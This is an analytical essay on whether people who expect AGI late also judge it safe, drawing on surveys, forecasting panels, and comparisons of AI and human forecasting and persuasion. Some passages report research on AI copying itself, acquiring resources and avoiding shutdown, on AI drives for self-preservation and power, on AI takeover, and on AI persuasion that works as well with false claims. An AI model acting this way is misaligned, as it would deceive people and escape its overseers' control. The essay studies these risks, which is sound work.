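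Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu expect AGI late and think it fairly safe, yet they hold neither the normal-technology view nor deep-learning skepticism. They co-founded Mechanize, a startup whose goal is to automate all work. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *AGI is still 30 years away* (2025), they put AGI in 2045 or later and rejected the framing of AI safety as a problem of "alignment". They also expected AI to make the economy double every year or two, a forecast far from the normal-technology view.

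Erdil's reasons for expecting a delay have more to do with hardware and data than with missing ideas. *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) gave a median of about 20 years for AI that can do all the work people can do remotely, with a 30% chance within ten. Erdil estimated that people earn about $20 trillion a year worldwide from such work. If the chipmaker Nvidia's revenue kept growing exponentially, it would reach that level in seven or eight years. He expected growth to slow well before then, as it did for internet companies after 2000. That slowdown had not appeared by November 2026, when Xinhua reported that Nvidia's quarterly revenue had doubled in a year.

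Erdil also compared computers with human brains, assuming that one brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second and eight billion perform roughly 10²⁵. He calculated that if chips keep getting cheaper at the current rate, $10 trillion a year would buy about ten times that much computing power in 20 years. He thinks AI will need at least as much computation as the people it replaces, and so considers 20 years a reasonable estimate for when AI's work will overtake people's in economic importance.

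Erdil's dates also depend on which event he is forecasting. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, which covers a discussion between Erdil and his former colleague Matthew Barnett, gives his median for US economic growth above 5% a year as 30 to 35 years away or more. Some of the difference from his other estimates may reflect a change of mind, but quoting only one figure would mislead readers about how soon he expects AI to matter.

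Their case for low risk is separate. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give too little evidence for the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They also argue that training gives developers much finer control over a model than evolution had over people, and that developers have made models safer by learning from earlier ones. The three wrote this partly to answer critics who say that Mechanize will destroy the world, so they have an interest in the conclusion.

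The premise that AI won't set off an explosion of progress by improving its own software does support both of their conclusions. Without an explosion, AGI takes longer and developers have more chances to correct mistakes. Erdil argues that a researcher's job is messier than writing code, and that AI research needs computing power for experiments as well as clever researchers. He gives a roughly 10% chance that, for at least a few months in the next decade, algorithms will improve ten times faster than before while the stock of computing power no more than doubles. He admits his arguments aren't very strong, and says if they failed he would think such an explosion about as likely as not.

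Erdil's median of about 20 years falls inside the 5 to 25 years that Byrnes thinks most likely, so their timelines can't explain their opposite views about danger. Byrnes expects a new kind of AI to go from unimpressive to superintelligent before anyone can react, even without recursive self-improvement. Erdil expects AI to keep depending on chips, data and a growing economy, which would leave people time to see what it does and change it.

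## What surveys and forecasting panels show

We can't tell how common each combination of beliefs is from a few well-known people such as Byrnes and Erdil. Researchers would have to ask many people when they expect AGI, how dangerous they think it would be and whether they see AI as a tool, and then compare each person's answers. Most surveys ask only some of these questions.

### Tools, agents and the date people want

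For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (February 2025), Severin Field asked AI experts about the beliefs behind the two skeptical views. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, and 111 (about 10%) took part. He defined AGI as AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists. Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). For five of the statements, the table gives the share of respondents who agreed and the average score in each profession.

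| Statement | Agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing ML paradigms can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
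| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

People who thought future AIs would be tools also tended to think that we can always turn AI off and that the risks are overstated, a cluster of beliefs Field calls "AI as a controllable tool". Others expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and they tended to think that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Field calls this cluster "AI as an uncontrollable agent". The two clusters closely match the tool argument and the superintelligence view, so these beliefs occur together in practice and not just in the essays that describe them.

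The clusters overlap more than their names suggest. Of the respondents, 43% thought catastrophic risks were overstated and 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least 20% must have thought the risks were overstated but still a reason for researchers to be concerned.

The first two statements in the table come closest to measuring whether someone expects AGI late. Field writes that believing AGI is too far away correlates highly with other beliefs. But neither statement is among the five with the strongest correlations, which he used to build his clusters. The averages by profession only partly fit the pattern. Safety researchers were the most likely to think existing methods can produce AGI and the least likely to think the risks overstated. People in industry, however, were slightly less inclined than academics to call AGI too far away but more inclined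 to call the risks overstated. The safety researchers' averages are also all multiples of one-seventh, so they probably come from only seven people. Field found most of his safety researchers through an AI safety fellowship.

The wording is also a problem, because "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about" combines a date with a judgment about worry. Someone who expects AGI in 2070 and is worried would disagree with it, as would someone who expects AGI in 2028 and isn't worried. Any correlation between this statement and "risks are overstated" arises partly because both are about whether to worry. The statement about existing paradigms avoids this problem because it expresses the main claim of deep-learning skepticism without mentioning a date or a danger.

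Field asked respondents when we *should* build AGI, with answers ranging from never to as fast as possible, but not when they expected it to arrive. People in the tool cluster wanted it sooner, which makes sense because someone who trusts the off switch has less reason to wait. Respondents who wanted AGI soon gave the off-switch statement an average of 3.4, compared with 1.8 for those who never wanted it built. A reader who mistook these preferences for forecasts would conclude that people who see AI as a tool expect AGI soon, which is the opposite of the pattern this survey might have tested.

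### Agreement about arrival, disagreement about danger

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI risk to work through their disagreement. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes eight weeks of reading, forecasting and video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median "concerned" participant.

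Nine of the 11 skeptics were superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate predictions. The other two were experts on AI risk or related subjects. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, and others in the effective altruism movement recommended the 11 concerned participants, all experts. The institute chose the skeptics for their low estimates of risk, so they didn't necessarily hold the normal-technology view, which didn't have a name yet, or doubt deep learning. These are the medians for each group.

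| Forecast | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |
| Powerful AI exists by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| AI causes severe harm within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

"Powerful AI" here means AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The two groups agreed almost exactly on whether it would arrive by 2100. Dividing each group's catastrophe probability by its arrival probability gives a conditional risk of roughly 0.13% for the skeptics and 23% for the concerned. The groups were about 167 times apart before this adjustment and 170 times apart after it, so doubts about arrival by 2100 explain none of the gap. (Dividing medians is only approximate, but no reasonable correction would change this much.)

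The definition of catastrophe also matters. Rosenberg and colleagues counted only human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with the world economy below $1 trillion a year or the population below a million. An AI takeover that left billions of people alive in a working economy would not have counted. The skeptics' calm may therefore partly reflect confidence that people would survive, rather than that they would stay in control.

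But the skeptics expected people to stay in charge for a long time. Although they thought powerful AI was very likely this century, their median date for AI displacing humans as the main force in the world was 405 years later than the concerned group's. Some argued that causing severe harm would also require strong physical abilities, or that a "long tail" of tasks would still need people. These arguments resemble Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between what AI can do and how much power it has. The institute lists the long delay the skeptics expected between powerful AI and AI dominance as a question for further research.

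Rosenberg and colleagues name four main sources of disagreement: how long it will take for AI to far exceed people in every relevant domain, how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society will respond. The first is about timing, but it concerns a different milestone from AGI, so someone could accept an early date for AGI and still differ from the concerned group on all four.

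Participants also looked for cruxes that events would settle by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Skeptics would become more worried if testers found these abilities, while a negative finding would reassure the concerned participants. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical skeptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%. AI's near-term economic effects and many measures of its capabilities were not strong cruxes.

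One would expect this if the two groups disagreed mainly about conditional risk. The groups also wanted different evidence. The concerned would learn most from questions about alignment, whereas the skeptics cared more about lethal technologies and AI systems seeking power. The Forecasting Research Institute gives another, less interesting explanation for the 5% figure, which is that people would probably already disagree less if one question could settle much of a large disagreement.

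The two groups' forecasts were closest for the next thousand years. The skeptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned a 40% chance, that AI would cause extinction, halve the human population or make people's quality of life very poor. If the yearly risk were constant, a 30% chance over a thousand years would mean about a 2.7% chance by 2100, far more than the 0.12% chance the skeptics gave of an existential catastrophe by then. So they must have expected most of the harm either to come later or to fall short of an existential catastrophe. It would be misleading to say that the skeptics thought AI was safe, because many of them considered their own forecasts worryingly high. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

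Rosenberg and colleagues did find a possible common cause. The skeptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, which would lead someone both to expect a late takeover and to doubt that extinction will come this century. The concerned started from the fact that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones, as humans did with large mammals on most continents. Someone could hold either of these general assumptions about history without a view on neural networks or hospitals.

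The concerned forecasters were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps. A commenter on the institute's summary suggested that this might have nothing to do with temperament, because anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain why it will happen, while a skeptic can point to the past. Another commenter replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, so having to rely on one is still a weakness.

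### What larger groups expect

Only 22 people took part, so the exact medians are a weak basis for generalizing. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports what was then the largest survey of AI researchers, with 2,778 respondents. It was conducted in October 2023 and published in a journal two years later. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Assuming that such machines will exist, respondents gave a median probability of 5% to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as human extinction, and 38% of them gave it at least 10%.

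Because this question assumes that advanced AI will arrive, it comes close to measuring conditional risk, though without an end date. The typical researcher in the survey expected human-level machines around the middle of the century and thought they carried a real but fairly small chance of disaster, well below the concerned group's estimate and far above the superforecasters'.

The dates depend heavily on wording. When Grace and colleagues asked other respondents when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply, the 50% date was 2116, almost 70 years later than the date for tasks. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. Slow adoption doesn't explain the gap, because Grace and colleagues told both groups to consider only feasibility. The same researcher could apparently count as expecting AGI in the middle of this century or early in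 the next, depending on which question they received.

In a survey published in March 2025 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, 76% of 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This claim is narrower than the one in Field's survey, because someone could doubt that scaling is enough and still expect neural networks with some additions to succeed. In Grace and colleagues' survey, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. If the same proportions held in a single group, at least 34% of its members would both doubt scaling and give an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. The surveys reached different people at different times, but doubts about deep learning seem to go often with concern about AI.

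More recent forecasts come from LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes its monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, other technologists, superforecasters and the general public. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost.

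In April and May 2026, the median expert on the LEAP panel gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming this would happen, the median expert expected it by 2050. Superforecasters also gave 80%, but their median year was 2047. The superforecasters in the 2023 project were far less worried about AI than the experts, but LEAP's superforecasters didn't expect AGI later than its experts did.

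Strictly speaking, the panelists were forecasting what other panelists would say. According to the discussion under *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute revised its account of an earlier, similarly worded question after critics pointed out that people had been predicting the panel's judgment rather than the event.

LEAP also tests the comparison with electricity. Panelists rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, where credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. On average, experts gave a 35% chance to level 8, more than to any other level, and a combined 35% to levels 9 and 10. Among experts who answered both times, the share who thought level 8 the most likely rose from 38% to 53% over the nine months to spring 2026.

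The normal-technology view compares AI to electricity, and that comparison is popular among experts and becoming more so. But if AI became as important as electricity by 2040, it would have done so faster than electricity did. The scale measures how much a technology matters, and a technology as important as electricity could still be hard to control.

In May and June 2026, the panel estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The questions used a slow scenario for AI progress up to 2030, in which AI is a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's estimates.

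| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The same panel considered both scenarios, so the fivefold difference by 2100 reflects panelists' view that faster progress would itself make AI more dangerous, rather than a split between worried people with short timelines and calm people with long ones. In their written reasons, both optimists and pessimists said faster progress would leave less time for policy and society to adapt.

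Part of the difference must come from arrival, since slow progress may delay AGI for a long time. But for arrival alone to explain the difference, experts would have to think that a world with only capable assistants in 2030 had about a 20% chance of getting AGI in the following 70 years. Longer exposure to the danger can't explain most of the difference either, because half of the 10% falls before 2050. So the experts seem to believe that an early date raises conditional risk, a direct effect that the common-cause explanation leaves out.

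People who think an AI catastrophe is unlikely may still expect accidents. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that by 2050 an event driven by AI would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave 62% and the public 35%.

### The same person's date and danger

Groups that expect AGI sooner tend to be more worried. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a group of forecasters, most of them with some experience in AI, who expected human-level AI very early. In February 2026, organizers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for people who work on existential risks, surveyed attendees and published 59 responses in *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*. The table compares these two groups with the larger surveys.

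| Group | Typical date for AGI or similar | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's forecasters | 2030 | Over 10% for outcomes like extinction, according to three-quarters of them |
| Summit attendees | 2033 | 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 |
| Grace and colleagues' AI researchers | 2047 | 5% for outcomes like extinction, given human-level machines |
| LEAP experts | 2050, if it comes by 2100 | 2% to 10% for a catastrophe by 2100, depending on progress |

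The same pattern appears when respondents are grouped by where they studied. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, by the team behind the survey of AI researchers, reports that respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected human-level machines earlier and gave a higher median probability of extinction or disempowerment. Few of them probably belong to the community that produced the scenario for 2027, so the pattern doesn't seem to be confined to that community.

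Comparing groups can mislead, however. People who already worry about AI are more likely to attend a summit on existential risk, and the summit's culture may encourage the beliefs that advanced AI is near and that it is dangerous. We need to know whether people who expect advanced AI sooner worry more than others in the same group.

The summit survey did compare the same people's answers. It found a correlation of −0.25, on a scale from −1 to 1, between the year someone expected AGI and their estimate of the risk. People who expected AGI later tended to be less worried. Squaring the correlation shows that the expected dates account for only about 6% of the variation in risk estimates. With 59 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.48 to just above zero, so the true correlation could be moderate or absent.

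Almost everyone in this group expected AGI long before 2100, so doubts about whether it would arrive can't have affected the result much. The result is therefore closer than it first appears to a correlation with how risky people think AGI would be if it arrives. Respondents who expected AGI after 2032 also leaned substantially toward spending less on preventing takeover by misaligned AI, while those who expected it earlier leaned toward spending more.

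But this group is poorly suited to testing views about late AGI, because half of the dates fell between 2031 and 2036 and the latest was 2045. Attendance may also hide the link between expecting AGI late and thinking it safe. If people go to such a summit because they either expect AGI soon or think it very dangerous, most attendees who expect it late will think it very dangerous. People who expect it late and think it safe, such as LeCun, presumably wouldn't attend, so the correlation will be weaker among attendees than outside the summit.

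Machine-learning researchers would be a better group. Heninger (2022), in *Against a general factor of doom*, checked a few pairs of answers from the 2022 survey of AI researchers. One pair was the probability that people go extinct because they lose control of human-level AI and the probability that such AI arrives within ten years. He wrote that these answers "didn't look correlated". This is weak evidence against the pattern among ordinary researchers, because only 162 people received that version of the extinction question and a correlation as small as the summit's would be hard to see by eye.

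Anyone could properly test whether the people who expect advanced AI late also think it safe, because AI Impacts has published the anonymized answers to its 2023 survey. The answers might also show how respondents view AI, since about 650 of them rated how likely AI systems in 2043 were to have traits such as taking actions to attain power. Grace and colleagues assigned many of the questions at random, so roughly 400 people should have rated these traits and also estimated both a date for human-level machines and a probability of disaster.

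### The reasons people give in public

Podcast guests who think AI is safe sometimes argue that it is safe because it will arrive late. In *Why They Disagree* (2026, first released in December 2025), Koçak, Puranam and Truong studied what guests said about AI risk on Lex Fridman's podcast between 2018 and early 2026. They had language models break each guest's argument into premises and label every premise as a fact, a forecast, a definition, a causal belief or a value. Two models did each task separately, and a third combined their work. Two people checked the results for 30 guests.

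The models then compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk to find "root" disagreements, those that would remain even if the speakers settled all the others. About 40% of these were about cause and effect, 26% about forecasts, 19% about present facts and 11% about values. The two sides mostly agree on how good or bad the possible outcomes would be, so the results give little support to the idea that skeptics simply care less about extinction.

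The study found three root disagreements between LeCun and Yampolskiy. They differ over whether capabilities will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, whether having many good AI systems could make failures recoverable, and whether people's record of finding countermeasures applies to disasters they can't recover from. Four other disagreements would disappear if they agreed about gradual arrival. One of LeCun's countermeasures is a personal AI assistant that blocks persuasive attacks from other AI systems, much like a spam filter. This would work only if people had such assistants by the time the attacks came, so his confidence here also depends partly on how progress unfolds.

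Ten optimists argued that there was no credible near-term path to superintelligence. Six arguments relied instead on the idea that AI lacks the drives evolution gave animals because people design it. That is a reason to expect low conditional risk whenever superintelligence arrives. The most common pessimistic argument, made by 12 speakers, was that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals that had no place for humans.

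Podcast guests aren't a representative sample, and Koçak and colleagues analyze what speakers say rather than how they came to believe it. Someone who already feels that AI is harmless might mention its late arrival to persuade an interviewer.

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that people disagree about whether AGI will transform society because they hold different theories of history, with different assumptions about whether intelligence needs biology, how far ahead anyone can predict technology, and whether technological progress tends to accelerate. These assumptions could affect when people expect AGI even if they agree about neural networks. But people who share a theory of history can evidently still disagree about the danger. The camp that expects a transformation includes both Kurzweil, who welcomes it, and Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* warned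 of its dangers.

### What correlations leave open

The summit survey found a correlation of −0.25 between the expected date of advanced AI and estimated risk. The normal-technology view alone would account for this if it had a correlation of 0.5 with a later date and −0.5 with risk, since 0.5 × −0.5 = −0.25. But extra time to prepare or beliefs copied from peers could produce the same correlation.

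If a survey also measured the view, researchers could check whether the correlation between expected date and perceived danger disappears among people who hold the view equally strongly. Field asked about the view and the danger but not the date, and the summit organizers asked about the date and the danger but not the view. The 2023 survey answers from AI researchers are the best data for this test.

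That test could mislead in both directions. If the survey measured people's view badly, some correlation between date and risk would remain even if the view explained all of it. If the correlation vanished, a general mood might be responsible. Heninger suspects that some people first decide how doomed they feel and then answer every specific question to match. Such a mood would also influence whether they called AI a tool or an agent. Fisher and Severini report that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who fears that AI could cause human extinction, has attributed the split between optimists and pessimists to disposition and said that he is "mildly depressed".

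Unfamiliarity with the arguments might play a similar role. Field found that experts who knew terms such as "instrumental convergence" were less likely to think the risks were overstated, and he suggested that some skepticism comes from not knowing the research. But the correlation was only −0.23, and people who take the risk seriously also have more reason to read about it. Grace's team also found that researchers who had thought little about the subject gave the same median probability of extinction or disempowerment, 5%, as respondents overall.

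Field ran an experiment, which can separate causes that a correlation can't. He randomly assigned each respondent one of four short texts, including a warning by Stuart Russell and a magazine article that didn't mention existential risk, and asked about their beliefs before and after. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to show that the readings had an effect. With only 87 people remaining, split among four texts, he could have detected only a large change, and a few minutes of reading is unlikely to overturn someone's view of AI. To test for a common cause, an experiment would have to change only people's expected date and see whether their estimates of conditional risk changed too.

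The next best method is to follow the same people over time, which LEAP is well placed to do. The 2023 project offers only a hint about what makes people update. Rosenberg and colleagues found that one of the most informative cruxes for each group was whether its *own* peers would change their minds about AI risk by 2030. People may be deferring to their peers, or they may reasonably think that only important new evidence would persuade people they trust.

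The surveys of AI researchers recorded one large change in dates. Between 2022 and 2023, a period that included the release of ChatGPT, the 50% date for human-level machines moved from 2060 to 2047. Over the same period, the median estimate of disaster stayed at 5% and the mean fell from 14% to 9%. The estimates should have risen if early arrival by itself makes people more worried, as LEAP's experts say it should. The lack of a rise fits a common cause if the new models changed researchers' dates but not their idea of what AI is. But governments also started paying much more attention to AI in 2023, which may have reassured researchers enough to cancel out the effect of the earlier date. In the Forecasting Research Institute's project, three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates gave greater attention from policymakers and the public as the reason.

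## How the skeptics' predictions about AI abilities have fared

Narayanan and Kapoor mostly predict that AI's effects will be slow rather than that models will be weak, but in 2025 they also predicted two limits on its abilities. They wrote that AI won't forecast geopolitical events such as elections meaningfully better than trained people, "particularly teams of humans and especially if augmented with simple automated tools". They predicted the same about persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

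Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions are hard to refute as worded. An AI system that beat amateurs wouldn't refute them, and neither would one that narrowly beat professionals. They also have no end date, so a tie between AI and professionals is consistent with them but can't show that they will hold.

### Forecasting

The forecasting site Metaculus runs a seasonal contest, the Metaculus Cup, in which people and AI systems forecast the same events. In September 2026 AI systems took the top two places. No AI had won the Cup before, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026).

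The Cup covers the right kind of subject. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander says it has about fifty questions, including some on elections and on whether the US would attack Iran. But he says that with so few questions, luck plays a large part. More than a thousand people entered in spring 2026, and the winner of a contest that size is usually both skilled and lucky. People enter alone, with or without training, so the Cup doesn't test teams of trained forecasters.

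The AI systems that forecast best are specialized ones that startups build on top of general models. Metaculus also enters its own simpler bots, each made from a commercial model and a news search. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, these bots came 37th in the summer 2025 Cup, 23rd that fall and 33rd in spring 2026. They ranked in the top few percent of all entrants, but around the middle or somewhat lower among people who answered most of the questions.

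A better test of the prediction is Metaculus's regular match between ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's average score per question against the professionals, where zero would be a tie.

| Round | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
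| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Metaculus scores forecasts on a logarithmic scale. A lead of 20 points means that when the bots gave 50% to what happened, the professionals typically gave about 61%. With a lead of 0.26 points, they would have given 50.1%.

The summer result has a p-value of 0.935, which implies a margin of error of about six points either way. The professionals or the bots could therefore be several points better, but a gap like the one in 2025 is very unlikely. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, much worse than the best ten.

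This match pits AI against a team of trained people, as the prediction requires, but many of its questions aren't about geopolitics. *FutureEval Spring Results* gives two typical examples from the previous round: how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter, and whether OpenAI would file to go public by a certain date.

A third comparison comes from ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the startup Cassi AI, splits each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines the forecasts of several models. It ranked above the superforecasters on questions drawn from prediction markets, but the institute thought the evidence was more consistent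 with parity than with an AI lead.

Good Judgment, a firm that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects to this comparison in Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*. The human forecasts date from July 2024, and the superforecasters made them largely alone, with little updating. They normally discuss questions and revise their answers, and research behind the firm found that teams beat individuals. Good Judgment has an obvious interest in the matter, but it is right that ForecastBench doesn't test teams. (It also wrote that Metaculus's professionals were beating the bots by a large margin, which was no longer true in the 2026 rounds.)

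Parity on the market questions is also harder to interpret because the AI systems could see the market price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, checked 527 ForecastBench entrants and found that none reliably beat the price, after allowing for the number tested. The two that came closest were a Cassi system and the median superforecaster. A system could therefore come close to the superforecasters just by copying the market.

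This result is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's view that trained people are already close to the limit that chance sets on forecasting. If they are right, AI should catch up with trained people and then stop improving. Jutarnji list's *Stižu superprognostičari* (2026) raises the question of whether there are limits that neither people nor AI can pass. If there aren't, or if they are well above the human level, the bots' score should soon become positive and keep rising. The change between spring and summer 2026 was well within the range of chance, so it doesn't show which is happening.

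Narayanan and Kapoor's view that speed matters much less in forecasting than in chess has fared less well. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. He changed his mind a year later. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he says speed is AI's main advantage, because a model can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. Speed has so far helped AI match the best forecasters rather than surpass them, but it evidently matters more than Narayanan and Kapoor expected.

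AI is still weaker on conditional questions, such as how a change in police funding would affect crime. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that experts at the Forecasting Research Institute still consider superforecasters better at these. Governments deciding on a policy need these answers more than they need election forecasts.

### Persuasion

AI has a much clearer lead in persuasion, though the tests match Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction less closely. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after chatting by text with an AI system or a person, without being told which it was.

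The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They helped choose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and could win cash prizes. The debaters shifted opinions by 8.3 points compared with a neutral chat, and the AI systems shifted opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did. AI beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. The researchers also estimated each debater's and layperson's ability separately, and none scored above the AI average.

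AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI systems wrote 294 words almost instantly. Hackenburg and colleagues then coached the debaters for eight hours, letting them practice against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. This narrowed the gap but didn't close it. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it exactly tied with the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation strongly predicted how persuasive it was, and false claims worked about as well as true ones.

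So the prediction's condition about teams and simple tools could matter a lot. The researchers disabled copying and pasting, and persuaders couldn't type while waiting for a reply. A campaign team with a file of prepared answers could send far more information than one debater typing alone, but nobody has tested whether that would be enough to match AI.

Changing someone's opinion of a policy is also different from getting them to act against their own interest. The fourth experiment came closer to testing the latter by letting participants donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and experienced fundraisers raised it by about 7 pence. Donating cost participants money, but those who gave may have been doing what they wanted. No ethics board would approve a closer test of the prediction, such as trying to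 convince people to hand over their savings to a fraudster.

The effects also faded. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation.

Hackenburg and colleagues asked whether repeated conversations might make the effect last. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla found little effect when the persuasion was covert. They also studied people's opinions, not whether people could be persuaded to act against their own interest.

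The table compares the tests with the wording of the two predictions.

| Test | Trained people? | A team? | Right subject? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus Cup, September 2026 | Some | No | Partly | AI first and second |
| Metaculus professionals, summer 2026 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Tie |
| ForecastBench, July 2026 | Yes | No | Partly | Tie with forecasts from 2024 |
| Chats about policy | Yes | No | No, opinions only | AI clearly ahead |
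| Chats about donating | Yes | No | Partly, with £1 at stake | AI clearly ahead |

The forecasting prediction has held so far, but by a much smaller margin than it would have in 2025. The persuasion prediction hasn't really been tested as worded, but it is now harder to justify by assuming that skilled people are already about as persuasive as anyone could be.

### Brooks's scorecard and Marcus's bets

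Deep-learning skeptics have made more predictions with dates. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who once directed MIT's AI laboratory, published a list on January 1, 2018, and has graded himself every New Year's Day since. He predicted that between 2023 and 2027 people would agree on a "next big thing" beyond deep learning. After ChatGPT became popular, he decided that large language models were the next big thing and marked himself right.

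His timing was excellent. But large language models are a form of deep learning, so anyone in 2018 who took the prediction to mean that the field would move on to something else, or that neural networks were nearly exhausted, would have been wrong.

Brooks also predicted that dexterous robot hands wouldn't be generally available before 2030, and that no robot would seem as intelligent and attentive as a dog before 2048. These predictions can't be confirmed until those dates, though they could be proved wrong sooner. AI's progress with text and mathematics does little to contradict them.

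In 2022 Marcus offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet that AI would be able to do fewer than three of five tasks by the end of 2029. The tasks were to follow a film, understand a novel, cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, write a long program without bugs, and turn ordinary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. Musk didn't take the bet. In 2024 Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Brundage wins if AI can do eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027.

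It is too early to say who will win, but some of the tasks look much easier than they did. AI systems now produce computer-checked proofs, and the leading models' results on the ARC games suggest that AI may soon be able to learn an unfamiliar video game. Other tasks on the 2024 list are extremely hard, including writing a Pulitzer-worthy book, writing an Oscar-worthy screenplay and making a Nobel-worthy discovery. Even if AI did everything on the list except these three, Brundage would lose, because seven tasks are not enough to win.

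Marcus could therefore win even if AGI arrives first. His bet is a fair test of his claim that AI will still have important weaknesses in 2027, but not of whether AI will be powerful enough by then to transform the economy or be dangerous.

### What forecasters expected of AI

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 80 experts and 89 superforecasters for probabilities on the same questions and rewarded accuracy. This avoided two problems with pundits, who choose their own questions and often grade their own answers.

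One question was when AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. It did so in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3% chance, while domain experts had given it 8.6%, nearly four times as high.

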